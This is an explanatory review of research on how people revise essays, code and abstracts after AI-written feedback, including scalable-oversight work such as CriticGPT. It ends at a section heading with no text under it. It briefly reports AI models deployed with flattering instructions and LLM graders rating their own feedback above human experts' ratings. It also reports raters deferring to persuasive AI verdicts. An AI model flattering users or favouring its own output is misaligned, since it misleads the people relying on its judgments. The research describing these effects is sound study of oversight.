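# How people revise their work after feedback written by AI

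## Testing a critique by the revision it produces

AI models now write critiques of student essays, program code, scientific peer reviews and translations. A critique, also called feedback, points out a fault in a piece of work or suggests a change. The person who receives it, the reviser, can follow it, adapt it, ignore it or never open it. The work may therefore stay the same even after a good critique, or get worse if the reviser follows a bad one. For this reason, researchers in education, software engineering and AI safety study how often people act on feedback and whether the revised work is better than it would have been without it.

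### From draft to graded revision

The full sequence is a draft, an AI critique, a human decision, a revision and a grade. In an invented example, a student named Ana writes a one-page letter asking her university to keep the library open later. Her draft misspells "accommodate", claims without evidence that most students study at night, and correctly gives the current closing time as 8 p.m. An AI model suggests correcting the spelling, backing the claim about night-time study with a figure from the student union's survey, and changing the closing time to 10 p.m. The first two suggestions are sound, meaning they would improve the letter. The last is flawed because the library does close at 8. Ana fixes the spelling, changes the closing time, and skips the survey because finding it would take an hour. A grader who does not know which version came first gives the draft 60 points out of 100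 and the revision 62.

Ana acted on two of the three comments, so her uptake rate, the share of critiques followed by a matching change, is 67%. Some researchers instead measure the share of people who made at least one matching change, and by that measure Ana is a full success. Others ask people what they intend to do, although *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) found that peer reviewers often meant to revise but followed through inconsistently. In all of these measures, the corrected spelling and the false closing time count equally.

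The spelling correction is a surface revision, which changes spelling, grammar, wording or format but not meaning. The new closing time is a substantive revision, which changes content, argument, evidence, structure or, in software, what the program does. A substantive revision can make the work worse, as Ana's only one did by putting an error into a letter that had been correct. Adopting a flawed suggestion, as she did here, is called over-trust, and leaving a sound one unread or unadopted, as she did with the survey, is called under-use. Ana did both in one sitting, so a single score for how much she "trusts AI" would leave out most of what happened.

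Quality gain is the improvement from draft to revision beyond what revising without the critique would have brought. Ana's two extra points may not all come from the critique, because she might have caught the misspelling on a second reading. If classmates with similar drafts and the same extra half hour, but no AI comments, gained three points on average, then Ana would probably have scored a point higher without the feedback.

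### Comparing groups of revisers

Nobody can watch Ana revise the same letter both with and without the comments, so researchers compare groups, ideally formed at random. But many people who get feedback do not read it. Suppose a teacher assigns AI feedback to 100 students and none to another 100, and only 40 of the first group open it. Comparing those 40 with the group that got no feedback could mislead, because students who open optional feedback may well be the more conscientious ones, who would have revised better anyway.

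An intention-to-treat comparison avoids this by keeping everyone in the group they started in and comparing all 100 people in one group with all 100 in the other, whether or not they used what they were given. If the feedback raises the scores of the 40 readers by five points and does nothing for the other 60, the comparison shows an average gain of two points. That is the right figure for a school deciding whether to offer the tool, but it understates the effect on students who read the comments.

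Studies also grade on different scales, some out of 5 and some out of 100. Cohen's d puts their results on a common scale by dividing the difference between two group averages by the spread of individual scores. If one class averages 75 and another 70, and individual scores typically lie about 10 points from their class average (the standard deviation), d is 0.5. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, translate a d of 0.50 as roughly a move from the 50th to the 70th percentile. Because d depends on the spread, the same five-point difference gives a d of 1 when the standard deviation is only 5 points.

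### Why AI safety researchers care

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give more answers like those they rated highly. If the raters miss a bug, training can reward code that contains it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, call this reliance on raters a fundamental limit of RLHF, since models will produce work that even seasoned experts cannot reliably assess. Research on ways to help people judge such work is called scalable oversight. Perhaps the simplest proposal is to have a model write a critique listing the faults and a person check the list, which should be easier than finding the faults from scratch. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a 2022 post by a former colleague of OpenAI's alignment team, describes AI help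 in noticing subtle problems as a critical step in the most realistic current plans for aligning powerful systems.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes model-written critiques among its methods, but warns that a rater who receives a persuasive ready-made answer might always defer to it, in which case the human adds nothing. It is therefore important to find out whether a critique actually helped. The easiest way is to ask people whether it was helpful, but this is a poor test.

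Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people prefer the plans that help them more, using step-by-step plans for answering maths and trivia questions. Their 126 participants said which of two AI-written plans would help them more, then worked through one chosen at random. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual participants also did about equally well with plans they had picked and plans they had rejected, so differences in personal taste don't explain the result. The study used plans rather than critiques, and participants judged them before use. A reviser who rates a comment after acting on it has more information.

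Even after revising, people's own judgment of the result may not show whether the feedback helped. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), people revised their work after critical feedback, some of them with an AI-written positive summary attached. Those who got the summary thought more highly of their revisions than those who didn't, but measured quality, on a scale from 4 to 20, did not differ significantly between the groups.

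### The first experiments with AI critics

Research on AI critiques as an aid to oversight goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team trained language models to criticise short summaries, and asked paid evaluators to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some evaluators worked alone, while others saw eight model-written critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. The assisted evaluators listed about 50% more faults.

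That number alone could mean that people were accepting bad critiques, so the team had writers plant a hard-to-detect flaw in some summaries. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers also judged whether each listed fault was real, and they accepted about the same share in both cases (71% with critiques, 73% without). This is good evidence that the critiques helped people notice flaws, but weaker evidence that people judged better as a result. In an earlier experiment, the team asked evaluators to compare answers, which is closer to what RLHF raters do. Human-written critiques significantly improved accuracy there, while the improvement from model-written critiques was within the noise.

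In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them, so that there would be known bugs to test on. Contractors then rated critiques from 1 to 7 on criteria including whether the critique caught the known bug, whether it left out serious problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or petty complaints. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique.

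In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors opened a review form that CriticGPT had already filled in, and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided contractors. A second contractor preferred the assisted review to the unassisted one more than 60% of the time.

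But that is still a rating of critiques. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would be to train code-writing models on human ratings made with and without AI critiques, then compare the code those models write. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models, but noted that it might not if critics introduced new and consistent biases into the ratings. Since then, AI critics have moved into everyday work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that comments from an OpenAI code reviewer lead authors to change their code 52.7% of the time.

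### Revisers, judges and models that revise

The assisted evaluators and contractors in these experiments judged what was wrong with a summary or a program, but they did not have to fix it. Researchers can check such judgments against a known answer, which makes over-trust fairly easy to measure.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured over-reliance and under-reliance on an AI assistant among people checking facts in AI-written sentences. Over-reliance was how much worse people with the assistant did than people without it on sentences the assistant had got wrong. Under-reliance was how often people with the assistant still made mistakes on sentences it had got right. The comparison below covers 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low.

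| What the rater saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly below no assistance |

Evidence alone helped people when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right but misled people when it was wrong.

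It is uncertain how far this carries over to revisers. A reviser who accepts that a paragraph lacks evidence must still find the evidence and write it in, and can fail at either. A revised essay usually has no answer key, so someone has to grade it. But a reviser often knows the work better than the critic, and can benefit from a mistaken comment in a way that a count of right and wrong verdicts would not measure. For example, a complaint about the wrong sentence may send the writer back to a paragraph that did need work.

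Much of the technical work has a model do the revising, which is far cheaper than recruiting people. Saunders and colleagues had models rewrite summaries in response to a critique and also improve them without one, a comparison that many human studies lack. The critique-based rewrites were better only when the team generated several critiques and picked the best by a model's own helpfulness score, and small models gained little or nothing from either kind of rewriting. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weaker model raised a stronger model's first-attempt score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 50.51% to 51.99%.

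Other researchers use the revising model to train the critic. *Closing the Loop* (2024) has a language model play the student who revises an economics essay, and tunes the feedback to improve the simulated revision as much as possible. *Critique-RL* (2025) found a weakness in this approach when training a critic through a model that revises its own answers. The critic's suggestions became more useful, but it did not learn to tell good answers from bad ones well enough, so the paper added a separate first stage of training for that skill. A test that scores only the revisions can miss the same skill, because it gives a critic little credit for recognising work that needs no change.

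Models are a doubtful stand-in for people when testing how a critique affects revision. A model is typically told to address the critique, whereas Ana had a reason not to, since it meant an hour of searching. What helps a model may also differ from what helps a person. Balepur and colleagues had an AI agent follow the same plans as their human participants, and the plan that worked better for the agent also worked better for people on 57% of maths questions and 63% of trivia questions. Those rates are above chance, but not by enough for simulated students to replace real ones.

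### What to ask of each study

How to read any result on human revisers depends on what the researchers counted as uptake, who graded the revised work, and what the comparison group did. An experiment by Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, shows how much these details matter. They had 198 people write two emails, one about a wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revise each after feedback from an AI model. Each participant got one of four versions of the same model, whose instructions ranged from being accurate and independent to agreeing and flattering.

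Naveed and Fain measured how much the text changed but did not match comments to changes, so their study gives no uptake rate. People with the accurate version of the AI added about 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for those with a mildly flattering version. Another language model scored each email from 0 to 5 without being told which version had commented or whether the email was a draft or a revision. Final scores did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the additional words produced no improvement that this grader could detect.

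Scores rose by an average of 0.296 points from draft to revision. Because all four groups received AI feedback, the experiment can compare one style of feedback with another, but it can't show how much of that rise people would have achieved by rereading their own email.

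## Students revising essays with AI feedback or with none

*Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earliest randomised trials of feedback from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT. Unlike Naveed and Fain, the researchers had one group of students revise without any feedback. Students who revised with the model's comments did slightly better than that group.

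### A small gain on a school essay

The 459 students were tenth-graders at academic-track schools in Germany, learning English as a foreign language. Each wrote an argumentative essay for a task from the TOEFL iBT, a test that many universities use to check applicants' English. One randomly chosen group then revised their essays to address comments from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The control group got only a general instruction to revise. Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci write in *Democratizing Writing Support with AI* that the feedback drew on writing research and addressed each student's own draft.

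A computer program trained on expert-rated texts scored the essays. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) gives the program's agreement with human experts as 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. The program was therefore fairly good at ranking essays, but it is easier to tell a strong essay from a weak one than to tell a draft from a slightly better version of itself.

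The feedback group's revisions came out ahead by d = 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with feedback did as well as a student at about the 58th percentile of the control group. Or pick one student at random from each group: the one with feedback has the better revision about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the feedback did nothing. With 459 students in two groups of similar size, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.18 in either direction, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. (An analysis that takes the draft scores into account can narrow that margin.)

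The students then wrote a second essay on a new topic. Those who had received feedback earlier scored higher by d = 0.13, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.259). The trial was too small to distinguish a slight lasting benefit from none, and 0.13 is not much smaller than the 0.19 for the revision, so the result does not show that the feedback taught the students nothing.

The effects on how students felt were larger. Motivation for future writing tasks was higher in the feedback group by d = 0.36 and positive emotions by d = 0.34. The biggest difference was in perceived usefulness, at d = 1.19. By the same bell-curve conversion, that takes the average student to about the 88th percentile for perceived usefulness, compared with the 58th for the quality of the revision. The control students unsurprisingly gave lower usefulness ratings, since they were rating a bare instruction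 to revise. Still, anyone judging the feedback by student ratings alone would have expected the essays to improve much more than they did.

### Larger gains from human markers in Hong Kong

*Enhancing university level English proficiency with generative AI* (Chan, Lo and Wong, 2024) reports a similar trial with first-year university students in Hong Kong, in which instructors marked the essays. It describes a sample of 918 students, 342 with feedback from GPT-3.5 and 576 without. The students had 30 minutes to write about whether to ban children under five from using tablets and smartphones. They then had five minutes to prepare and 20 minutes to revise. For the feedback group, the preparation time included reading up to 500 words of comments.

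Two instructors marked each paper, and the final score was the average of their marks. Different instructors marked the drafts and the revisions. If the second set of markers was more generous, everyone's gain would look bigger, but the difference between the groups should stay about the same.

Students with AI feedback gained 7.59 marks on average, and students without it gained 4.47. Chan and colleagues report the effect as a correlation of 0.208 between receiving feedback and improving, which is equivalent to a d of about 0.43. The average student with feedback improved more than about two-thirds of the students without it did. This d is the difference in average gains divided by the spread of the gains (about 7.3 marks), so it is not strictly comparable with a d for essay scores. Gains often vary less between students than scores do, which makes d larger.

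The paper is also inconsistent about its sample size. Its statistical tests list 192 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size and here implies 194 students, not 918. The published averages also suggest 194. If students answered the 1-to-10 questions about their motivation and emotions in whole numbers, two groups of 97 could produce exactly the averages in the paper, but groups of 342 and 576 could not. With 194 students, the plausible range for d is about 0.14 to 0.71, which includes the German result. The Hong Kong trial therefore supports the view that AI feedback helped, but is weak evidence that it helped university students more than school students.

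*The impact of generative AI on essay revisions and student engagement*, a 2025 follow-up by Lo, Wong and Chan, used the same essay question and the same model, with a stated sample of 1,102. Students with AI feedback gained 8.31 marks. The control group's reported gain of 4.474227 marks matches the figure in the 2024 paper to six decimal places, but the group's average scores before and after revision imply a gain of 4.88. The degrees of freedom again imply a much smaller sample, about 232. Until someone explains these figures, the follow-up should not count as an independent replication.

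### Marks for following the advice

Lo and colleagues print the full prompt they gave ChatGPT, along with one student's draft, feedback and revision. The prompt contained the essay question and four learning objectives: engaging critically with the question, arguing towards a clear thesis, using academic vocabulary and formal English, and using correct spelling and grammar. They asked ChatGPT for general and specific guidance that would improve the essay and raise the student's grade. The markers' rubric covered language, organisation and content, so the feedback targeted much the same qualities that earned marks.

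ChatGPT pointed out that the student's thesis appeared only at the end of the essay, and the student moved it to the introduction, which made the argument easier to follow. ChatGPT also suggested phrases such as "empirical studies indicate" to strengthen the academic tone. The student added that phrase to an unsupported claim that children's brains are not formed by the age of five, but named no study. The sentence now sounds better supported than it is, and a marker who rewards academic language might well give it a higher mark.

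Automated scores might be even easier to raise in this way. If a program has learned to associate good essays with length, formal words and linking phrases, feedback asking for those things will raise the score whether or not the argument improves. This bias would inflate the effect that Meyer and colleagues measured, while random scoring errors would make d smaller by adding to the spread of scores. It is hard to say which matters more. The Hong Kong result is some reassurance, because human markers also saw an improvement, but they can give credit for unsupported academic phrasing too.

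Good teachers presumably base their advice on the criteria for good writing, and students who follow it seem to deserve better marks if the rubric captures what makes an essay good. To check whether it does, researchers would need graders who look for things the feedback did not address, such as whether the cited evidence exists.

### Students who choose to revise

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and later studies have not always used a newer model, but they have looked at other kinds of writing and other settings. *LLM feedback for academic writing* (2026), by Glüsing, Fleckenstein and colleagues, is about students' performance and engagement in academic writing; it is cited in *Think Before You Accept* (2026). In a paper for the AI conference AAAI 2026, Bühler and colleagues studied what happens when nobody assigns the feedback.

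Researchers analysed texts submitted between December 2023 and November 2024 to PEER, a free website for school students in Germany. The site used GPT-3 to comment on each text and suggest improvements. It kept no record of who submitted what, so the researchers treated very similar texts as versions of the same piece. They counted 18,741 different texts, of which students had resubmitted 2,800, or about 15%, at least once. An essay rewritten from scratch would probably have been counted as a new text, so the method was more likely to detect modest edits.

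OpenAI's o1 model scored each version on a five-point scale. Between the first and last versions, the overall score rose for 19.3% of the resubmitted texts, stayed the same for 67.3% and fell for 13%. The average gain was 0.067 points. Conclusions improved most, by 0.138 points. How much text students changed was almost unrelated to how much their scores improved.

Students who revised more often generally gained more:

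| Revisions | Number of texts | Average gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,864 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 527 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 195 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 52 | 0.135 |

Most students never come back to revise, so those who return for a fourth round are unusual. They may be more determined, have a teacher helping them, or have started with a text that had more room for improvement, so the table doesn't show that students in general should revise four times. Scores changed most between the first and second versions, by 0.045 points, and later changes were smaller and more erratic.

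Selection also complicates the finding that weak drafts improved most. Texts that started with a score of 1 or 2 gained 0.387 points, while those that started with 4 or 5 lost 0.035. Some of this would happen even if the feedback were useless, because of regression to the mean. Any scorer makes mistakes, and the lowest-scoring drafts include some that it marked too harshly. It is unlikely to repeat those mistakes to the same degree when it scores the revisions, so the average goes up. The average of the highest-scoring drafts tends to go down for the same reason. A control group would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

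Another difficulty, which Bühler and colleagues acknowledge, is that an LLM grading essays revised with another LLM's feedback may prefer text that resembles what an LLM would write. Chen and colleagues found a related bias when they compared feedback from o1 and from teaching assistants on short answers about programming. An LLM grader rated its own feedback more highly than human experts did. The graders were rating feedback, not student essays, but a student who copies a model's suggested wording puts some of the model's text into the essay. In an earlier test, o1's overall scores correlated at 0.74 with those of teachers, which makes it a reasonable tool for ranking essays but doesn't rule out such a preference.

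The voluntary-use study is therefore much better evidence about how often students revise than about how much the feedback helped. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot support causal claims.

### What revising without feedback isolates

The randomised trials can support causal claims, but critics may object that "no feedback" is too easy a comparison, since few people doubt that specific comments are better than nothing. A teacher deciding how to spend an hour of class time wants to know whether the AI's comments are better than a checklist, a classmate's remarks or her own. *Teacher peer or AI* (Weidlich et al., 2025) compared feedback from teachers, peers and an LLM.

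A no-feedback group shows how much students improve without comments, which a comparison between two kinds of feedback can't show. In Hong Kong, the control group received no comments and still gained 59% as much as the feedback group. No feedback is also the realistic alternative for many students, because their teachers don't have time to comment on every draft.

Comments can also give students a reason to keep working. Chan and colleagues suggest this may have happened in their own trial, where the essay did not count towards a grade. They accept that the whole gain might have come from greater motivation rather than from the content of the advice. Motivation scores correlated very strongly with improvement (0.88), but students reported their motivation after revising, so some may have felt motivated because the revision had gone well. Comparison with a no-feedback group can't separate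 the effect of the advice from the effect of motivation, because it measures the overall effect of being given a critique, including any encouragement that comes with it.

Researchers can isolate the effect of comments on a person's own text by giving the control group general material instead. Kinder and colleagues (2025), whose trial Chen and colleagues summarise, did this with 269 trainee teachers in Germany, who had to judge a fictional colleague's recommendation about a pupil. Some got GPT-4 comments on their own answers, and the rest all got the same expert-written explanation. When the trainees judged a second case, raters who did not know which feedback each had received gave slightly higher marks to the GPT-4 group's justifications, but that group was no more likely to reach the right decision.

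In *AI feedback effects on argumentative writing*, Jansen, Pünjer and colleagues (2026) had 801 secondary students write argumentative texts, then gave one group AI feedback and the other prompts to give themselves feedback. The AI feedback helped weaker writers most, and the self-feedback prompts helped stronger writers most. So a prompt to look critically at a draft may help a good writer as much as an AI critique does, or more. If the control group is only told to revise, researchers would miss this and could credit the AI critique with improvements that students were able to make alone.

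## Surface and substantive changes after AI and teacher feedback

A student can raise an essay's score by correcting the grammar, adding evidence or rethinking the argument, but an average gain in marks doesn't show which of these happened. Researchers find out by comparing the draft with the revision and classifying each change. The results matter because of a common worry that AI critiques lead people to polish a text without improving what it says.

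### Classifying a revision

Many schemes for classifying revisions go back to a taxonomy that Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published in 1981. Guislain (1988) reproduces it in *Revision*, in a review of the research. The taxonomy divides surface changes into formal changes, such as corrections to spelling or punctuation, and meaning-preserving changes, which reword a sentence. It divides substantive changes, which alter meaning, into macrostructure changes, which would require a different summary of the whole text, and microstructure changes, which would not.

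Suppose Ana's letter to her university contains this paragraph: "The library close at 8 p.m. Most students study at night, and many of them share a room. The university should therefore keep the library open until midnight." She could edit it in any of these ways:

| Edit | Type in the 1981 taxonomy | Surface or substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "close" to "closes" | Formal | Surface |
| Replace "share a room" with "have a roommate" | Meaning-preserving | Surface |
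| Add a survey figure for how many students study at night | Microstructure | Substantive |
| Ask for a night study room in the halls instead of longer library hours | Macrostructure | Substantive |

The survey figure adds information, but a one-line summary would still be that Ana wants the library open later. The request for a study room does change the summary.

Some changes are harder to classify as surface or substantive. If Ana moves her request to the top of the paragraph, the information stays the same but the argument may become easier to follow. Afrin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation and Classification of Evidence and Reasoning Revisions in Argumentative Writing*, count reorganisation as a surface change. *Explicating peer feedback quality and its impact on feedback implementation* counts comments on organisation as comments on meaning. Two teams could therefore report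 different shares of surface revision for identical essays. *Translating AI and peer feedback in sustainability-oriented STEM teacher education* (2026) avoids the problem with a four-step scale: no revision, surface, structural, and "reconceptual", meaning that the writer reframed the central question.

### The Twente experiment

An experiment from the University of Twente in the Netherlands compared how students used feedback from a teacher and from an AI model. Farrokhnia, Latifi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*, randomly assigned 70 graduate students to three groups. Each student wrote an argumentative essay and revised it after receiving feedback. One group's feedback came from a teacher. Another's came from a model given a zero-shot prompt, which asks for feedback without giving examples. The third group's came from a model given a chain-of-thought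 prompt, which tells the model to work through the task step by step.

The researchers graded both the feedback and the essays with a rubric based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, which breaks an argument into parts such as the claim, the evidence, the reasoning that links them and the reply to objections. The chain-of-thought feedback scored higher than both the zero-shot feedback and the teacher's. But it did not lead to significantly greater improvement in the essays, and the teacher's comments produced comparable gains.

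Farrokhnia and colleagues conclude that good feedback is not enough, and that much depends on whether students engage with it and use it. Students made less use of the AI's feedback than its quality would suggest, but their essays did not improve measurably less than those of students who got feedback from a teacher.

The AI's feedback scored higher but led to similar gains, perhaps because students acted on a smaller share of its comments or benefited less from each one they acted on. The rubric may instead have measured qualities that don't help students revise. Feedback that covers every part of Toulmin's model would presumably score well, even if a student had time to address only two.

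The groups were also small, with about 23 students in each. A comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 in Cohen's d, three times the gain that Meyer and colleagues found for AI feedback over none. The better-rated feedback could therefore have helped a good deal more without the experiment detecting it. The quality of the AI's feedback, unlike the teacher's, was also related to the quality of the student's first draft, so students who got the best AI comments differed from the others before they revised.

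Liu and Shi (2026), in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, ran a larger trial, with 287 undergraduates in the analysis. An instructor and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote comments of similar length on the same criteria (thesis, argument structure, evidence and clarity). Both kinds of feedback raised the quality of revised essays over a control group, by d = 0.59 for the teacher and 0.60 for the AI. Liu and Shi had decided in advance to treat a difference below 0.35 between the two as negligible, and their test ruled out a larger difference. This is much stronger evidence that teacher and AI feedback were about equally useful than a non-significant difference among 70 students would be.

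Other comparisons had different results. Weidlich et al. concealed who had written the feedback, and students found the teacher's harder to accept and were less willing to revise in response to it. Yet the teacher's feedback produced the largest improvements in argumentation and formal quality, while the LLM's produced the smallest improvement overall. In *Revising with Humans and AI* (2026), learners of English who received AI feedback revised their essays better, while those who received teacher feedback did better on a new writing task. These studies used different models, prompts and teachers, so there may be no general answer to whether AI or teacher feedback is better.

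### Schoolchildren who were asked for more evidence

These score comparisons don't show what kinds of changes students made. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and the RAND Corporation have classified the changes in essays by children who used a program called eRevise. The children hear and read an article, such as one about a United Nations project to fight poverty in Kenya, and then write an essay arguing whether its author makes a convincing case. The program counts how many of the article's main topics the essay mentions and how many specific details it gives. It then selects from messages that experts wrote in advance, which ask the child to use more evidence, add detail or explain how the evidence supports the argument.

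Although no language model writes the comments in eRevise, they are useful for understanding AI feedback. None of them is about spelling or grammar, so they show what students do when feedback asks only for substantive changes. In the original study, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that 30 students covered more of the article's topics in their second draft and 8 covered fewer. Scores did not improve significantly on the aspects of writing that the feedback left out.

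Afrin and colleagues compared the first and second drafts of 143 fifth- and sixth-graders, sentence by sentence. They found 1,475 changes, of which 386 concerned evidence and 389 concerned reasoning. The other 700 included new claims as well as changes to wording and grammar, so at least 775 changes, or about 53%, were substantive. But 35% of the children changed no evidence, and 7% changed neither evidence nor reasoning.

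Many of the substantive changes did not do what the feedback asked for. One child added a sentence about malaria making adults ill and killing children, which an earlier sentence had already said. Another, arguing that the world can defeat poverty, added that children in the village could not afford school fees, which supports the opposite view. Afrin and colleagues labelled such additions as repeated or irrelevant evidence. Afrin and Litman (2023) later called them undesirable revisions in *Predicting Desirable Revisions of Evidence and Reasoning in Argumentative Writing*, where they define a desirable revision as one that should improve the essay in response to the feedback.

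Other researchers had already rated each essay from 0 to 3 for how much its use of evidence and reasoning had improved in line with the feedback. The total number of evidence changes was not significantly related to this rating (a correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The rating was related to adding relevant evidence but not to adding repeated or irrelevant evidence. Counting substantive revisions would therefore have been a poor way to tell whether the feedback had helped.

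A newer version of the program, eRevise+RF, also comments on students' revisions. For example, a child who repeats old evidence gets a message saying so before writing a third draft. In *eRevise+RF*, Liu, Litman and colleagues (2025) tried it with 406 students in grades 4 to 8. Human coders examined 1,525 changes between first and second drafts and judged that 1,046 (69%) altered the meaning. The average number of topics from the article rose from 2.20 in the first draft to 2.79 in the second and 2.93 in the third, but the study had no comparison group.

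Liu and colleagues also tested whether software could code the revisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their classifier scored 0.96 at separating surface changes from changes of meaning, but only 0.70 at telling successful revisions from unsuccessful ones. Most of its errors in judging success involved revisions that people had judged unsuccessful, so an automatic count would tend to overstate how often feedback led to successful revisions. Li, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Automated Evaluation of Revision Patterns in Young Student Writing*, report that on a related task GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, agreed only moderately with human coders about changes to evidence, and less well about changes to explanations.

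Feedback from current AI tools can also shift students towards deeper changes. *From product scoring to online language processing* (2026) compared second-language writers who received AI-supported feedback on their writing process, writers who received feedback on the finished text, and a control group. In the process-feedback group, the share of revisions that went beyond local wording rose from 15% at the start to 28% in the second feedback session. The share reached 27% in the text-feedback group and stayed lower in the control group. On a later transfer task, it was 24% with process feedback and 20% with text feedback.

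The share of deeper revisions was under a third even at its highest, compared with 69% among the eRevise+RF children. The two figures are not really comparable, because Liu and colleagues compared finished sentences, while the second-language study counted each revision event during a task. A writer who fixes three typos and adds one new argument might produce four events but only one changed sentence.

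### Comments without a name on them

Students may also follow AI comments less often simply because they distrust AI. One way to check is to hide where the comments come from. Lu, Ju and colleagues write that students who did not know the source rejected more than 40% of AI feedback on their academic writing, and less than 20% of instructors' feedback. The figures come from an earlier experiment by a different team, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT effectively complement teacher assessment of undergraduate students' academic writing?*

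In that experiment, 46 undergraduates in southern China wrote a Chinese abstract of about 300 words for a research article. A week later, each received a form with two sets of comments, one from the teacher and one from GPT-3.5, labelled "Assessment 1" and "Assessment 2" in varying order. The students had an hour to revise. Coders then compared the two versions of each abstract and marked every comment that called for action as fully implemented, partially implemented or rejected.

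Students rejected 40.1% of the AI's comments and 19.8% of the teacher's. The paper's results section gives implementation rates of 39.6% for the AI and 67.6% for the teacher, but its discussion gives 59.9% and 80.2%. The higher rates count every comment that students didn't reject. The lower ones probably count only comments that students implemented in full. If so, students partly implemented about 20% of the AI's comments and 13% of the teacher's, and the gap between the AI and the teacher is wider for full implementation than for full and partial implementation combined.

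"Rejected" is also a strong word, since the coders recorded only that no matching change appeared. They counted a student who considered a comment and disagreed with it the same as one who didn't understand it or ran out of time. Students also had only one hour for both sets of comments, and the AI's set was longer. The gap might have been smaller if each student had received only one set.

The AI made general suggestions far more often (d = 1.29), while the teacher more often gave specific solutions (d = 0.86), explanations and praise. All nine students interviewed said they understood and agreed with the teacher's comments more. One of the weaker writers doubted that she could improve without clear instructions on what to revise. Another student complained that the AI had suggested adding information that was already in the draft.

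Stronger writers were more positive about the AI's comments, and all three whom the researchers interviewed preferred them to the teacher's. One valued having to work out the changes for herself. The AI had told another to add background, while the teacher had told her to cut it. She checked both suggestions against the marking criteria and sided with the AI.

### Why students leave AI comments unused

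Hiding the source rules out the simplest form of prejudice against AI, although students might still have guessed which comments came from a machine. Yu (2026), in *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, tested the effect of the label directly by having 52 advanced learners of Chinese revise the same essay, written by someone else, using identical AI-written feedback. Half believed the feedback came from an AI system and half from an experienced teacher.

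Those who thought the feedback came from AI made more replacements, 11.0 on average against 7.6. The p-value was 0.017, which would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for testing four types of revision. A replacement can be a single character or a whole sentence, so the result does not show whether the extra changes were substantive. Still, it does not support the idea that people revise less because they know a comment came from AI.

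Another possible explanation is that models comment mostly on surface faults. Lu, Ju and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, write that LLMs tend to prioritise grammar and syntax while experts more often address deeper problems, especially when the marking criteria aren't explicit. *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction* (2026) finds that the good results for AI writing feedback come mostly from short-term studies and surface-level language outcomes. This focus on surface faults could well explain what happens when a student asks a chatbot to improve an essay.

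It is a poor explanation for the rejected comments in China, though. The form there had five sections, one on language and four on the purpose, method, findings and implications of the research. The Twente experiment also concerned feedback on argument. When researchers prompt a model with criteria for content, it comments on content, but some students still leave much of its advice unused.

People surely make so many small changes partly because surface faults are easier to fix. Correcting a verb takes seconds, while finding a survey may take an hour. But people often skip even easy corrections. Yu cites a study in which students corrected only about 57% of the errors that the writing program Grammarly had flagged. Ease alone also can't explain why students follow a teacher more than an AI, unless the AI's comments ask for harder changes or give less help in making them.

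Students may lack the knowledge to make deeper changes. The eRevise essays are good evidence of this, since many children tried to add evidence but added something irrelevant or repeated. It would also explain the gap between the AI and the teacher in China. A general suggestion leaves the student to work out the solution, which suits a strong writer but may be of little use to a weak one. In Liu and Shi's study, the AI and teacher comments were similar in length and criteria, and the revised essays were equally good, which is consistent with this explanation.

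Vague comments combined with limited skill seem the most likely reason for the gap in the Chinese experiment, but the case for this is far from complete. It relies partly on nine interviews, and newer models may be less vague than GPT-3.5. Some of the unused comments were also wrong, such as a suggestion to add information that the draft already contained. The coders recorded each comment's type and whether students followed it, but not whether it was sound, so students may have been right not to follow some of the 40%.

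### An experiment that could separate the explanations

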